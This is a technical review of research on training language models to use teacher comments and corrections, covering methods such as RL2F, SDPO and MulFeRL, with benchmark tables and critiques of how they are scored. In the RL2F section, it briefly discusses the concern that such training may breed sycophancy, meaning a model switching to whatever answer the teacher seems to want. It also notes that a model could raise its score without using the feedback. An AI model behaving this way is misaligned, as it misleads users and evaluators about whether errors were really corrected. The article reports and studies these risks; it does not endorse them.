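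The clearest recent evidence of resistance comes from *The Cost of Conversation (2026)*, in which models answered questions about videos and then received clues that contradicted their answers. Fourteen open-weight models repeated the refuted answer in 29–65% of such turns. Four frontier models repeated it in 14.7–29.4%, and changed to an answer that fitted the clues in 38.9–61.7%. Grok 4.3 made such changes most often, followed by GPT-5.4 at 53.8%. A clue is easier to overlook than a direct statement that the answer is wrong, so the rates of repetition probably overstate resistance to explicit criticism. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the open-weight models, to ignore its earlier answers didn't help. Its accuracy was 54.7% with the instruction and 58.0% without it.

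## The view that taking correction can be trained

Prompting a model to disregard its wrong answers seems to help little, but developers can train it to make better use of comments. Two overlapping teams at Google DeepMind published methods for this in February 2026. Klissarov and colleagues call theirs Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback, or RL2F. Cook, Antognini and colleagues call theirs social meta-learning, after the way children learn how to learn from other people (*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*).

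Models trained with either method solve more problems over a conversation with a teacher than models with ordinary training do, even in subjects they weren't trained on. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from understanding the teacher's comments, because a model that only stopped repeating itself would also improve.

### Turning a problem into a dialogue

Both methods start from problems that software can mark, such as maths questions with a known answer. The student model makes an attempt. If the answer is wrong, a teacher with the reference solution or the test results points out the mistake without giving the answer, and the student tries again. The dialogue ends when the student gets the problem right or runs out of turns. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. As in LLF, the student sees only the comments during the dialogue, not the reward. The training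 software uses the reward afterwards to adjust the student's weights.

Learning therefore happens at two levels. In the inner loop, the student uses the comments in one dialogue to improve its answer, while its weights stay fixed. In the outer loop, training changes the weights after many dialogues so that the student gets better at using comments. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

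Cook and colleagues run the outer loop with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The student has eight separate dialogues about the same problem, and the software compares each reward *r* with the others:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight dialogues succeed and earn 1 each, each has an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the other six has an advantage of about −0.58. Training then makes the replies in the two successful dialogues more likely and the replies in the others less likely. If all eight fail, no dialogue is better than average and the student learns nothing from the problem. The teacher's hints help by letting the student sometimes solve problems it would never solve alone. Cook and colleagues also discount the reward by a factor of 0.7 per turn, so a success on the fourth attempt earns about a third as much as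 a success on the first.

However, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a model could raise its score in such dialogues while ignoring the feedback.

Researchers had tried the idea before with simpler teachers. Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, trained agents to pick up new tasks from a series of corrections in language. Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2025), in *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, used automatic comments much like LLF-Bench's, on tasks such as finishing a sentence in exactly four words. They trained a Llama 2 model on five kinds of writing task and tested it on four new kinds, allowing up to ten attempts at each problem. The skill carried over to the new tasks, but not by much. The trained model's average success rate was 58.5%,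 against 55.4% for the untrained model and 52.4% for a model trained without comments. With Llama 3 and up to 20 attempts, the figures were 85.2%, 84.2% and 84.0%.

### RL2F on mathematics

Klissarov and colleagues first trained Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, on the competition problems in Omni-MATH. They compared it with two versions trained in ordinary ways. One learned from written solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), making one attempt per problem and receiving no comments.

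On 500 held-out problems, the three versions did about equally well on the first attempt. The RL2F version then pulled further ahead with each round of feedback, as one would hope, since the versions differ only in what they do after feedback. On LiveCodeBench programming problems, where the teacher could see the unit tests, the RLVR version barely improved on the original model, while the RL2F version did better in the later turns.

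Gemini 2.5 Flash was a harder test because it already criticises and revises its own reasoning before it answers, so it might have had little left to learn. After RL2F training on a private set of difficult maths problems, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2 over several turns with a teacher. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no RL2F training. Single-turn training helped Flash only slightly.

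In the published conversation about the equation that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered with −1/z, the trained version began with the same answer. It switched to a constant after the first hint and reached the accepted answer, 1 + 1/√z, on its third attempt. But −1/z seems to be valid too, and the teacher conceded in its second comment that solutions which settle near a constant might also exist. The trained model was certainly more willing to change its answer, but it is harder to tell whether it corrected an error or worked out which of several answers the teacher wanted. Klissarov and colleagues themselves ask whether the training could encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user.

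The maths-trained Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved on other subjects, again with a teacher. Its score rose from 20.5% to 23.6% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, from 33.3% to 37.0% on Codeforces, and from 42% to 56% on Linguini, a set of puzzles about the rules of unfamiliar languages. The average rose from 31.93% to 38.86%, with two-thirds of the gain coming from Linguini. Single-turn training left the average at 31.86%.

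### Ten tasks without a teacher

The same model also attempted ten tasks in which nobody commented on its attempts. It had to learn from the results of its actions, as in Wordle, where the game marks the correct letters after each guess.

| Task | Original model | Single-turn training | RL2F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code editing (Aider Polyglot) | 21.33 | 12.15 | 18.67 |
| Circuit decoding | 17.92 | 31.85 | 26.42 |
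| Eliciting user preferences | 29.32 | 27.40 | 32.50 |
| Maze navigation | 75.00 | 78.35 | 87.50 |
| Movie recommendations | 69.34 | 68.22 | 69.61 |
| Only Connect Wall | 53.00 | 44.75 | 72.00 |
| Poker | 36.82 | 36.95 | 38.71 |
| Twenty Questions | 91.75 | 91.60 | 95.50 |
| Word chaining | 36.50 | 34.68 | 35.50 |
| Wordle | 56.72 | 57.42 | 59.03 |

RL2F had the best score on seven of the ten. It made the model worse at code editing and word chaining, and on circuit decoding single-turn training did better still. (The averages printed in the paper, 51.65 for RL2F and 46.92 for the original model, aren't the means of these rows, which are about 53.5 and 48.8. The gap is nearly five points either way.)

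Klissarov and colleagues conclude that learning from feedback is "a fundamental cognitive capability" that generalises far beyond mathematics, but the table supports a weaker claim. More than four-fifths of the total gain comes from Only Connect Wall (sorting words into hidden groups), the mazes and circuit decoding. The average gain on the other seven tasks is about one point, and the paper gives no error margins for these scores, so some of the small differences may be noise.

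The drop in code editing seems more likely to come from training only on maths than from the dialogues. Single-turn maths training lowered the model's score on that task by nine points, while RL2F lowered it by less than three.

### Using the comment or just changing the answer

Klissarov and colleagues measure success over a conversation by cumulative accuracy, which counts a problem as solved once any attempt is right, as Jiang and colleagues' measure does. A model can therefore score higher just by retrying. The obvious control is to let the trained model retry without comments, but neither DeepMind paper seems to include it.

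Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, ran this control on thirteen open models that were not specially trained to use feedback. The table shows how many percentage points the models gained between their first and tenth attempts.

| Test | Retrying without comments | Comments from the same model | Comments from the best teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
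| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced about half as much gain as the best teacher did. If the same holds for trained models, much of any improvement in these experiments is unrelated to what the teacher wrote, though the remaining effect is still large.

Cook and colleagues have some evidence that their training does more than make the model's guesses more varied. After each comment, they calculated the model's loss on the correct answer, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. The loss fell as the conversation went on for a model trained on successful dialogues, but showed no clear trend for the original model. More varied guessing alone would be unlikely to make the loss fall steadily.

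The results of Cupiał and colleagues also suggest that it is better to train the student than the teacher. They had every model play both roles, and differences between students explained 77–97% of the variation in gains, compared with 1–12% for differences between teachers. Skill at using comments was partly separate from skill at the task. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tests, but Gemma usually gained more and finished ahead.

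RL2F gained most on Linguini, where results depend unusually heavily on what the teacher knows. In the same study, giving Gemma 4 teachers the answer raised final accuracy on Linguini from 19.5% to 46.3%, with much smaller effects on the other tests. A model trained to get the most from a well-informed teacher should do well on puzzles like Linguini's. It may gain less from a user who can see that something is wrong but doesn't know the answer.

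### Live practice and old transcripts

Cook and colleagues compared two ways of running the outer loop. In the offline version, they recorded dialogues between the untrained student and the teacher, discarded the dialogues that failed, and trained the student to imitate its own turns in the rest. In the online version, the student continued to have new dialogues with the teacher as training updated its weights. Both versions used Gemma 3 12B and 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH.

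Online training improved the use of feedback much more than offline training did. A likely reason is that an online student always practises on the mistakes it currently makes. Kumar and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), found that models trained on recorded corrections either could fix the original model's mistakes but not their own, or gave their best answer first and hardly revised it. But Cook and colleagues recorded only one batch of dialogues for the offline version, so repeating the recording and training might have narrowed the gap.

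The online dialogues had at most four turns, but the trained model kept improving for up to ten turns when tested. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the result, because a single-turn version with four times as many attempts per problem did about as well on the first turn but then fell behind.

A stronger teacher helped the student solve more problems at test time. It made little difference during training, so a developer without access to a better model can use a copy of the student as the teacher.

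The skill also transferred between mathematics and programming. A model trained on maths dialogues made better use of test results when it fixed its code, and a model trained on 2,000 programming problems made better use of hints about maths. Neither model did much better on the first attempt.

### When the user leaves something out

In these training dialogues, the student always has the complete problem from the start, but real users often leave something out and add it later. Cook and colleagues tested this case with Laban and Hayashi's maths and programming tasks, which are revealed one piece at a time.

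| Training on Omni-MATH | Maths problem given at once | Maths problem in pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Single-turn, written solutions | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| Single-turn, reinforcement learning | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| Dialogues, offline | 93.2% | 67.1% |
| Dialogues, online | 94.1% | 69.9% |

Single-turn training barely changed the scores in the second column. Training on online dialogues raised them by seven points, although the model had never practised with incomplete problems. It still scored 24 points lower than when it was given the whole problem at once.

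A model that lacks information should often ask for it. Reinforcement learning on dialogues teaches this slowly, because the student has to ask a useful question by chance before training can reinforce it. Cook and colleagues therefore added a preliminary stage called Q-priming. They recorded dialogues in which software sometimes replaced a wrong answer with a question, and trained the student to imitate these dialogues. The probability of replacement was 0.75 to the power of the turn number, so most questions came early. To get good questions, they showed the model the reference solution and prompted it to ask something informative.

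After this stage and the usual reinforcement learning, the model was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question about an incomplete problem, and it made far fewer premature attempts to answer. It also solved more Omni-MATH problems than a model primed on dialogues without the added questions.

The simulated user makes questions look cheaper than they are. It supplies the next piece of the problem on every turn, so the model loses nothing by asking, whereas a person who gets five questions about a simple request may give up. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, deal with part of this. They found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help, so they trained a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the request was really ambiguous. The other measures how much the user's reply helps:

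log p(correct answer with the reply) − log p(correct answer without it)

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward for the question is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the reward is 0. A separate model with fixed weights supplies the probabilities, so the student can't raise its reward by adjusting its own confidence. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses more realistic conditions. Its simulated users have limited patience, and the assistant doesn't know how much. The evaluation also includes real people who write their own requests and decide when to stop.

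### Correcting itself without a teacher

A model that has learned what teachers tend to point out might be able to correct itself without a teacher. This would have seemed unlikely in 2023, when *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues) tested models that reviewed their own answers. Earlier work had reported large improvements from such reviews, but Huang and colleagues noticed that the software in those experiments checked each answer and stopped as soon as one was right. They ran up to two rounds of review with and without this check.

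| Model and test | First answer | Review, stopped when right | Review without help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When software ends the review as soon as the model's answer is right, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one. Every score fell without that protection. The common sense test is multiple-choice with plausible wrong options, and the prompt to look for problems apparently led GPT-3.5 to switch to another option. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right.

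They also found that some apparent self-correction came from a poor first prompt. On one writing task, the review instructions explained the requirements better than the original instructions had. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8%, and reviewing its answers lowered its score to 75.1%.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) cites a finding that models can fix an error once they know where it is but struggle to locate the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. Tayal and colleagues add that a separately trained critic does better than a model that criticises itself. In these dialogues, the teacher finds the mistake for the model.

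Klissarov and colleagues therefore trained the student to predict the teacher's comments as well as respond to them. The teacher had the solution when it wrote each comment, but the student had to predict the comment from only the problem and the failed attempt, so it had to learn what tends to be wrong with attempts of that kind. At test time, the model answers, writes the comment it expects a teacher would make, and revises its answer. This version improved much more over several turns than models without such training, and even did better than the trained student did when it received comments from a real teacher that had the solution.

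That last result is surprising, since a teacher who has the solution should be able to help more. The scoring method may matter here too. If the test counts any right answer along the way, as cumulative accuracy does, it has the same flaw that Huang and colleagues found in earlier work. A fairer score would count only the answer the model itself chose to keep.

Song and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they measured the first answer, with no comments and no second attempt. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on two-turn dialogues to maximise

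expected reward − λ × (−log p(comment | problem, attempt)),

where λ sets how much the prediction of comments counts. The first term alone is ordinary training on dialogues. With that, the model solved 35.2% of a set of logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers at the first attempt, up from 5.8% before training. Adding the second term raised this to 88.0%. On the maths problems of MATH500, after training on a different set of problems, the increase was only from 52.3% to 56.7%.

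Predicting comments helps because the model can learn from each failed attempt, even when the reward is 0. The model in this experiment learned from comments by Qwen3-235B, which is almost thirty times its size, so it may also have absorbed some of the larger model's knowledge. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) suggests that a larger teacher isn't essential, because Gemma 4 31B could improve from critiques of its own attempts when those critiques were written with privileged information. It also reports that training on critiques worked better than training on corrected actions alone in every setting tested.

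Song and colleagues also let their model review its own answers for up to five rounds. It improved more than models that hadn't learned to predict comments, but the benefit levelled off after a few rounds. On the maths problems, rewarding useful self-criticism without training the model to predict comments made hardly any difference.

The method isn't new. Dialogue systems from 2016 learned to predict a teacher's response and gave better answers as a result, according to *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026). Training also doesn't work on every model. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* found that reinforcement learning didn't produce self-correction in Korean in models that reasoned poorly in that language to begin with. But Huang and colleagues were right to put "yet" in their title, because their result describes what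 prompting could do with the models of 2023, and training has since changed it.

### After the conversation

The outer loop permanently changes the model's weights, but it teaches the model how to use comments and doesn't store what later comments say. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe turning short-term adaptation into long-term knowledge as "a crucial frontier". *Cortex* (2026) addresses the same limitation by trying to train the gains from text in the prompt into the weights.

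Other researchers have extended the inner loop across several tasks instead. In *Meta-TTL* (2026), one model reads another's attempts and rewrites that model's instructions between episodes, and the outer loop improves how the first model does this. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write lessons for tasks the agent hadn't yet seen. In ALFWorld and the dungeon game MiniHack, the trained model's lessons helped more than an untrained model's on most of the new kinds of task.

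## The view that corrections belong in the weights

The training described in the previous section makes a model better at using comments, but the model still needs them in its prompt. Some researchers therefore train the model on the comments, so that it does better on its first attempt, before it receives any comment.

Training models on written corrections works in many experiments, and often works better than training on scores alone. But the advantage varies a lot between papers, and many of the tests use problems very similar or identical to those in training. The best-known method can also make models considerably worse at mathematics.

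### Training on revised answers

Early work used comments to produce better examples for a model to imitate. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) commented on a language model's summaries of 100 Reddit posts. The model wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and software kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to write the chosen revisions from the posts alone.

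Human evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to those by Reddit users in 51% of comparisons. A model trained on the unrevised summaries reached 44%. The test had only 100 posts, so each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the difference is weak evidence that the comments helped.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, repeated the experiment with 5,000 comments from paid annotators. This time a language model chose the best of five revisions by judging whether each incorporated the comment. The annotators also wrote the comparison summaries, which evaluators preferred to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time, so the new test was much harder.

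| Method | Preferred to the annotator's summary |
| --- | --- |
| Existing instruction-trained model | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on first drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model picking the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

Training on revisions beat training on first drafts by four points. It also did slightly better than training on the annotators' summaries, even though those were better than the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the revisions were easier for the model to imitate.

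The largest gain came from the reward model, which had learned from people's choices between pairs of summaries. Using it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the existing model, which had not been trained on comments, beat every trained model used without it. Simple comparisons were therefore at least as useful as comments here, although producing each summary this way takes much more computation.

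One weakness of the method is that the model imitates whole revisions, including any faults they still contain. Evaluators found that the chosen revisions fixed the main problem in the comment only 57.4% of the time. (Revisions written without seeing the comment fixed it 30.8% of the time.)

### How SDPO works

A newer approach uses the comment to work out which parts of the original answer were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's output probabilities. In self-distillation, the student and teacher are the same model, but only the teacher has the comment in its prompt. The teacher, which the paper calls the self-teacher, interprets the comment but doesn't write it.

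In their example, the model has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes "range(1, n + 1)", which includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Training then takes four steps:

1. The model answers the question, usually several times.
2. A user, a test program or another model gives feedback on each answer.
3. The software adds the feedback to the prompt and runs the model over the same answer again. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software only records how probable each token has become.
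4. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the feedback move towards its probabilities with it.

The loss that training reduces is

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ),

where x is the question, f is the feedback and y₍<t₎ is the answer up to token t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they match. Training treats the second set as fixed. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

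Suppose the answer has reached "range(1, n" and the model gives these probabilities to the next token (the numbers are made up):

| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + | 0.60 | 0.10 | log(0.10/0.60) = −1.8 |
| ) | 0.30 | 0.85 | log(0.85/0.30) = 1.0 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | log(0.05/0.10) = −0.7 |

With these advantages, training will make the plus sign less likely and the closing bracket more likely. The KL divergence at this token is about 0.83. Earlier in the answer, where the feedback hardly changes the probabilities, the advantages are close to 0 and training leaves the model's choices mostly unchanged.

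GRPO, which learns only from scores, gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. If two of eight attempts succeed, training makes every token in the other six less likely, including those in correct parts of the program. If all eight fail, GRPO learns nothing from the problem. SDPO can still learn then, because each failed attempt comes with its own error message.

The extra computation is small, because a model can score a finished answer much faster than it can write one.

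### What SDPO achieved

Hübotter and colleagues' main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with feedback such as "division by zero" or the details of a failed test. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 27.9% of them before training. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

However, the model was tested on the same 131 problems it trained on. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, point out that the evaluation held back half of the test cases but none of the problems. The comparison between SDPO and GRPO is still fair, because both trained on these problems. Hübotter and colleagues also compare SDPO's score with Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5%, but that comparison shows very little because Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial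 model, hadn't had this training.

They also varied the self-teacher's prompt. The standard version includes one of the model's own correct attempts at the problem, or an error message if there isn't one.

| What the self-teacher sees | Accuracy after 60 training steps |
| --- | --- |
| Error messages | 39.9% |
| The model's own correct attempts | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the attempt under review | 44.5% |

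With error messages alone, SDPO did about as well as GRPO did by the end of its training. SDPO's lead on this test therefore depends on combining feedback with examples of success, which require a score to find.

The last row resembles the copying that Gumaan found in small models. When the untrained self-teacher wrote its own answer with the failed attempt in view, the tests returned the same output as before in 30.0% of cases, compared with 10.1% without the failed attempt.

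Hübotter and colleagues also tried SDPO on science questions and on choosing software tools, where the model got only a score. Here the self-teacher received a successful attempt at the same question, so there was no language feedback in the usual sense. SDPO averaged 70.2% across five subjects and two models, against 66.6% for GRPO.

About nine-tenths of that gain came from chemistry. On chemistry questions, SDPO led GRPO by 6.4 points with Qwen3-8B and by 23.3 points with another small model, Olmo3-7B-Instruct. Across the other four subjects, its average lead was less than half a point, and it did worse than GRPO on biology with both models. According to Kim and colleagues, the chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights. SDPO seems to be very good at learning a small number of procedures.

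### Keeping the self-teacher useful

The student and self-teacher are the same model, so updating one also changes the other. When Hübotter and colleagues let the self-teacher use the latest weights, training eventually broke down, and accuracy on the programming problems never passed 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a self-teacher frozen at the starting weights and 49.3% with one that followed the student slowly. It was highest, at 50.6%, when the self-teacher stayed close to its starting point by mixing in the original model. Hübotter and colleagues also replaced the KL divergence with a symmetric version, which made training more stable.

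A harder limit is how well the model understands feedback to begin with. If a model would repeat its answer after reading a comment, it gives that answer's tokens much the same probabilities with the comment as without it. The advantages are then close to 0, so SDPO has almost nothing to train on. Feedback resistance in a conversation therefore limits this kind of training too. If the model misunderstands a comment, the training will reinforce the misunderstanding in the weights.

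The results for different model sizes fit this account. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with the size of the Qwen3 model, but SDPO did worse than GRPO with the older and weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B. A mixture that gave GRPO's advantage nine times the weight of SDPO's did better than SDPO alone with the smallest Qwen3 model, but slightly worse with the 8B one. Extrapolating the trend suggests that leading models would benefit more, but Hübotter and colleagues didn't test any model larger than 8 billion parameters, and leading models have less left to learn on such problems.

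The limit is clearest in models without instruction training. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), SDPO reduced Qwen3-8B-Base's score to 0 within 20 training steps on mathematics.

### Learning from the second attempt

Song and colleagues, whose training to predict comments appeared in the previous section, also developed a form of self-distillation. Their model makes an attempt, reads a comment and writes a second attempt. Training then changes how likely the model is to write that second attempt directly from the original question. The size and direction of the change depend on

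advantage = reward of the second attempt − average reward of the first attempts.

The software compares each second attempt with the average score of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts succeed and, after comments, all eight second attempts succeed. The first attempts average 0.25, so each second attempt has an advantage of 0.75. If the software used the second attempts' average instead, every advantage would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from comments that had worked. Unsuccessful revisions get a negative advantage, so the model learns from them too. This method worked better than training only on successful revisions, which is what Scheurer and colleagues' approach would suggest.

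On shortest-path puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B reached 83.0% at the first attempt with self-distillation and 90.5% with comment prediction, compared with 38.5% with GRPO. On the maths problems in MATH500, it reached 54.8% with self-distillation and 52.6% with GRPO. The gain may have been much smaller in maths because the test problems came from a different collection than the training problems, whereas the test puzzles were of the same kind as those in training.

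Song and colleagues also replaced the comments with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct, and self-distillation worked much less well. This is good evidence that the content of the comments matters, although the comments came from a much larger model.

### Training on critiques without rewards

Both SDPO's best version and Song and colleagues' method use scores as well as comments. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, tried to remove the scores. They put the comment before the question and trained the model to write the answer that had received it. The model learns which answers usually receive which comments, so users can put a favourable comment in the prompt to get an answer that fits it.

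Luo and colleagues call this a feedback-conditional policy. In theory, it gives an answer o to question x, with comment c, a probability proportional to

π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o),

which is the original model's probability of writing the answer times the probability that the answer would receive the comment. Suppose the original model is right 20% of the time, and a critic writes "correct and clear" about 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all answers are right and get this comment, and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 are wrong and get it. A model that had learned this relationship perfectly would be right 0.18/0.22, or 82%, of the time when prompted with "correct and clear".

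Real models learn the relationship between answers and comments only partly. Training on a fixed set of answers and comments raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on five maths tests from 27.0% to 28.8%. Luo and colleagues then had the model write new answers with favourable comments in the prompt, collected fresh comments on them and trained it again. This brought the average to 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%.

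The model had learned what the comments meant. On MATH500, it scored 68.5% when the prompt contained a favourable comment and 17.1% when it contained "Incoherent and incomplete" and similar criticism. Casual comments in the style of ordinary users were also useful. In a smaller version of the experiment, they led to an average of 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds, so real users' comments could be less helpful.

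Despite the paper's title, the method isn't entirely free of scores. The training objective contains no reward, but preparing the data still required judging the answers. For the first stage, Luo and colleagues chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem and used GPT-5-nano's numerical ratings to decide which comments counted as favourable.

Favourable comments can also push a model in an unwanted direction. When the prompts praised concise answers, the answers got shorter and shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers removed comments about length.

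### Commenting only when every attempt fails

If some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, GRPO can already learn from the difference. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses comments only when all eight attempts fail. GPT-4o then reads the failed attempts and writes a short summary of the main issue and how to fix it. The model makes eight more attempts using this summary, and can have one further round if they all fail.

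What happens next depends on the new attempts:

- If some succeed, the software applies GRPO to the new group.
- If all succeed, there is no difference within the group, so the software trains the model to favour the new attempts over the earlier failures.
- If all still fail after the last round, the software skips the problem.

The table shows average scores on five maths tests and three tests of science and general reasoning. The models received no comments at test time. All the training problems were in maths.

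| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.2% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| SDPO | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| Song and colleagues' comment prediction | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

MulFeRL's lead also held outside mathematics. On GPQA, a difficult science test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 50.2% when trained with MulFeRL and 43.9% when trained with GRPO. This result is stronger evidence of general improvement than a score on the training problems would be.

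Part of the lead could come from extra practice, since MulFeRL makes up to 24 attempts at a hard problem and GRPO makes eight. The main ablation removes the extra attempts, so it can't separate their effect from that of the comments. A more useful experiment varied the model that wrote the comments. With comments from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, MulFeRL averaged 61.3%, almost exactly GRPO's score. With comments from an untrained copy of the student, it averaged 65.6%. Extra attempts alone therefore don't seem to explain the gain, though bad comments could have cancelled some of the benefit of the extra attempts.

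MulFeRL's success is a little surprising because it trains the model with the comment still in its prompt, so any improvement has to carry over to attempts without it. Song and colleagues found that ordinary training on dialogues mostly didn't carry over in this way. Li and colleagues place the comment inside the model's reasoning instead of adding it to the question, which helped in their tests, but the two papers differ in too many other ways to identify what caused the different results.

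### Training the self-teacher too

In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) address another weakness of SDPO. As the student learns the easier corrections, adding feedback to the prompt makes less difference, and the self-teacher becomes worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Their method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), trains the self-teacher to interpret feedback.

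VPD alternates between two steps. The first trains the self-teacher, which is the model when it can read the feedback on each of its attempts, to give successful attempts a higher probability and failed ones a lower probability. A penalty keeps these probabilities close to the student's, so that the student can follow them. The second step is ordinary self-distillation, in which the student learns to match the improved self-teacher without seeing the feedback. The teacher and student still share one set of weights.

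The self-teacher can also change too fast. With Qwen3-1.7B on science questions, updating the teacher once every five student updates gave an average of 74.3%. Updating it after every student update gave 70.2%, and updating it after every tenth gave 69.3%.

On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 49.6% with VPD, 47.3% with SDPO and 45.6% with GRPO. On science questions, where the feedback was again a successful attempt, it reached 77.2%, 74.4% and 73.1%. VPD also worked when the model wrote its own critiques of failed attempts, averaging 78.1% on the science questions. Training with VPD took 30–55% longer than with SDPO.

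These gains are modest but fairly consistent. They came from using rewards to train the self-teacher, so VPD is partly a way of combining scores with comments. Li and colleagues also tried three simpler combinations that used both signals to adjust the same update. On LiveCodeBench, two of these did worse than SDPO and the third did only slightly better.

They report that GRPO remained clearly better both on difficult maths problems and with models that had no instruction training. SDPO collapsed in both cases, and VPD only delayed the decline.

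### Why models can get worse at mathematics

Kim and colleagues trained several models on about 14,000 maths problems and tested them on different ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did about 40% worse on AIME 2024 after training with SDPO. GRPO raised its score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

Their explanation is that the self-teacher is too confident because it has the solution in its prompt and so has no need to express doubt or check its work. Kim and colleagues asked the same model to solve 100 problems with and without a full solution in view. Without one, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and contained about 183 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the solution, they averaged 1,873 tokens and contained about nine. A student that imitates the second style writes as if it already had the answer, even on new problems where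 it doesn't, and is then less likely to notice a mistake.

To test this, they trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Training on the hesitant answers barely changed performance, while training on the confident ones reduced the score on AIME 2024 from 54.8% to 20.2%. So a model can get much worse even when it imitates only correct answers.

They also penalised ten words that express doubt during GRPO training, and the model again wrote shorter answers and solved fewer problems, though the decline was smaller than with SDPO. This supports their explanation, but in both experiments the answers with less doubt were also shorter, so the effect of expressing less doubt can't be fully separated from the effect of reasoning less.

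Hesitation isn't always useful. Hübotter and colleagues publish two answers to a chemistry question. The GRPO-trained model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times, wrote that it was going in circles, and chose the wrong option. The SDPO-trained model chose the right option in 764 tokens.

Kim and colleagues reconcile these results by looking at how varied the problems are. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 128 maths problems or fewer, SDPO learned those problems quickly and made the answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it began to fall behind GRPO even on the training problems. On new problems, SDPO left the model worse than before, especially when the training set was small. SDPO's excellent results on chemistry fit this pattern, since a few procedures cover most of the chemistry questions.

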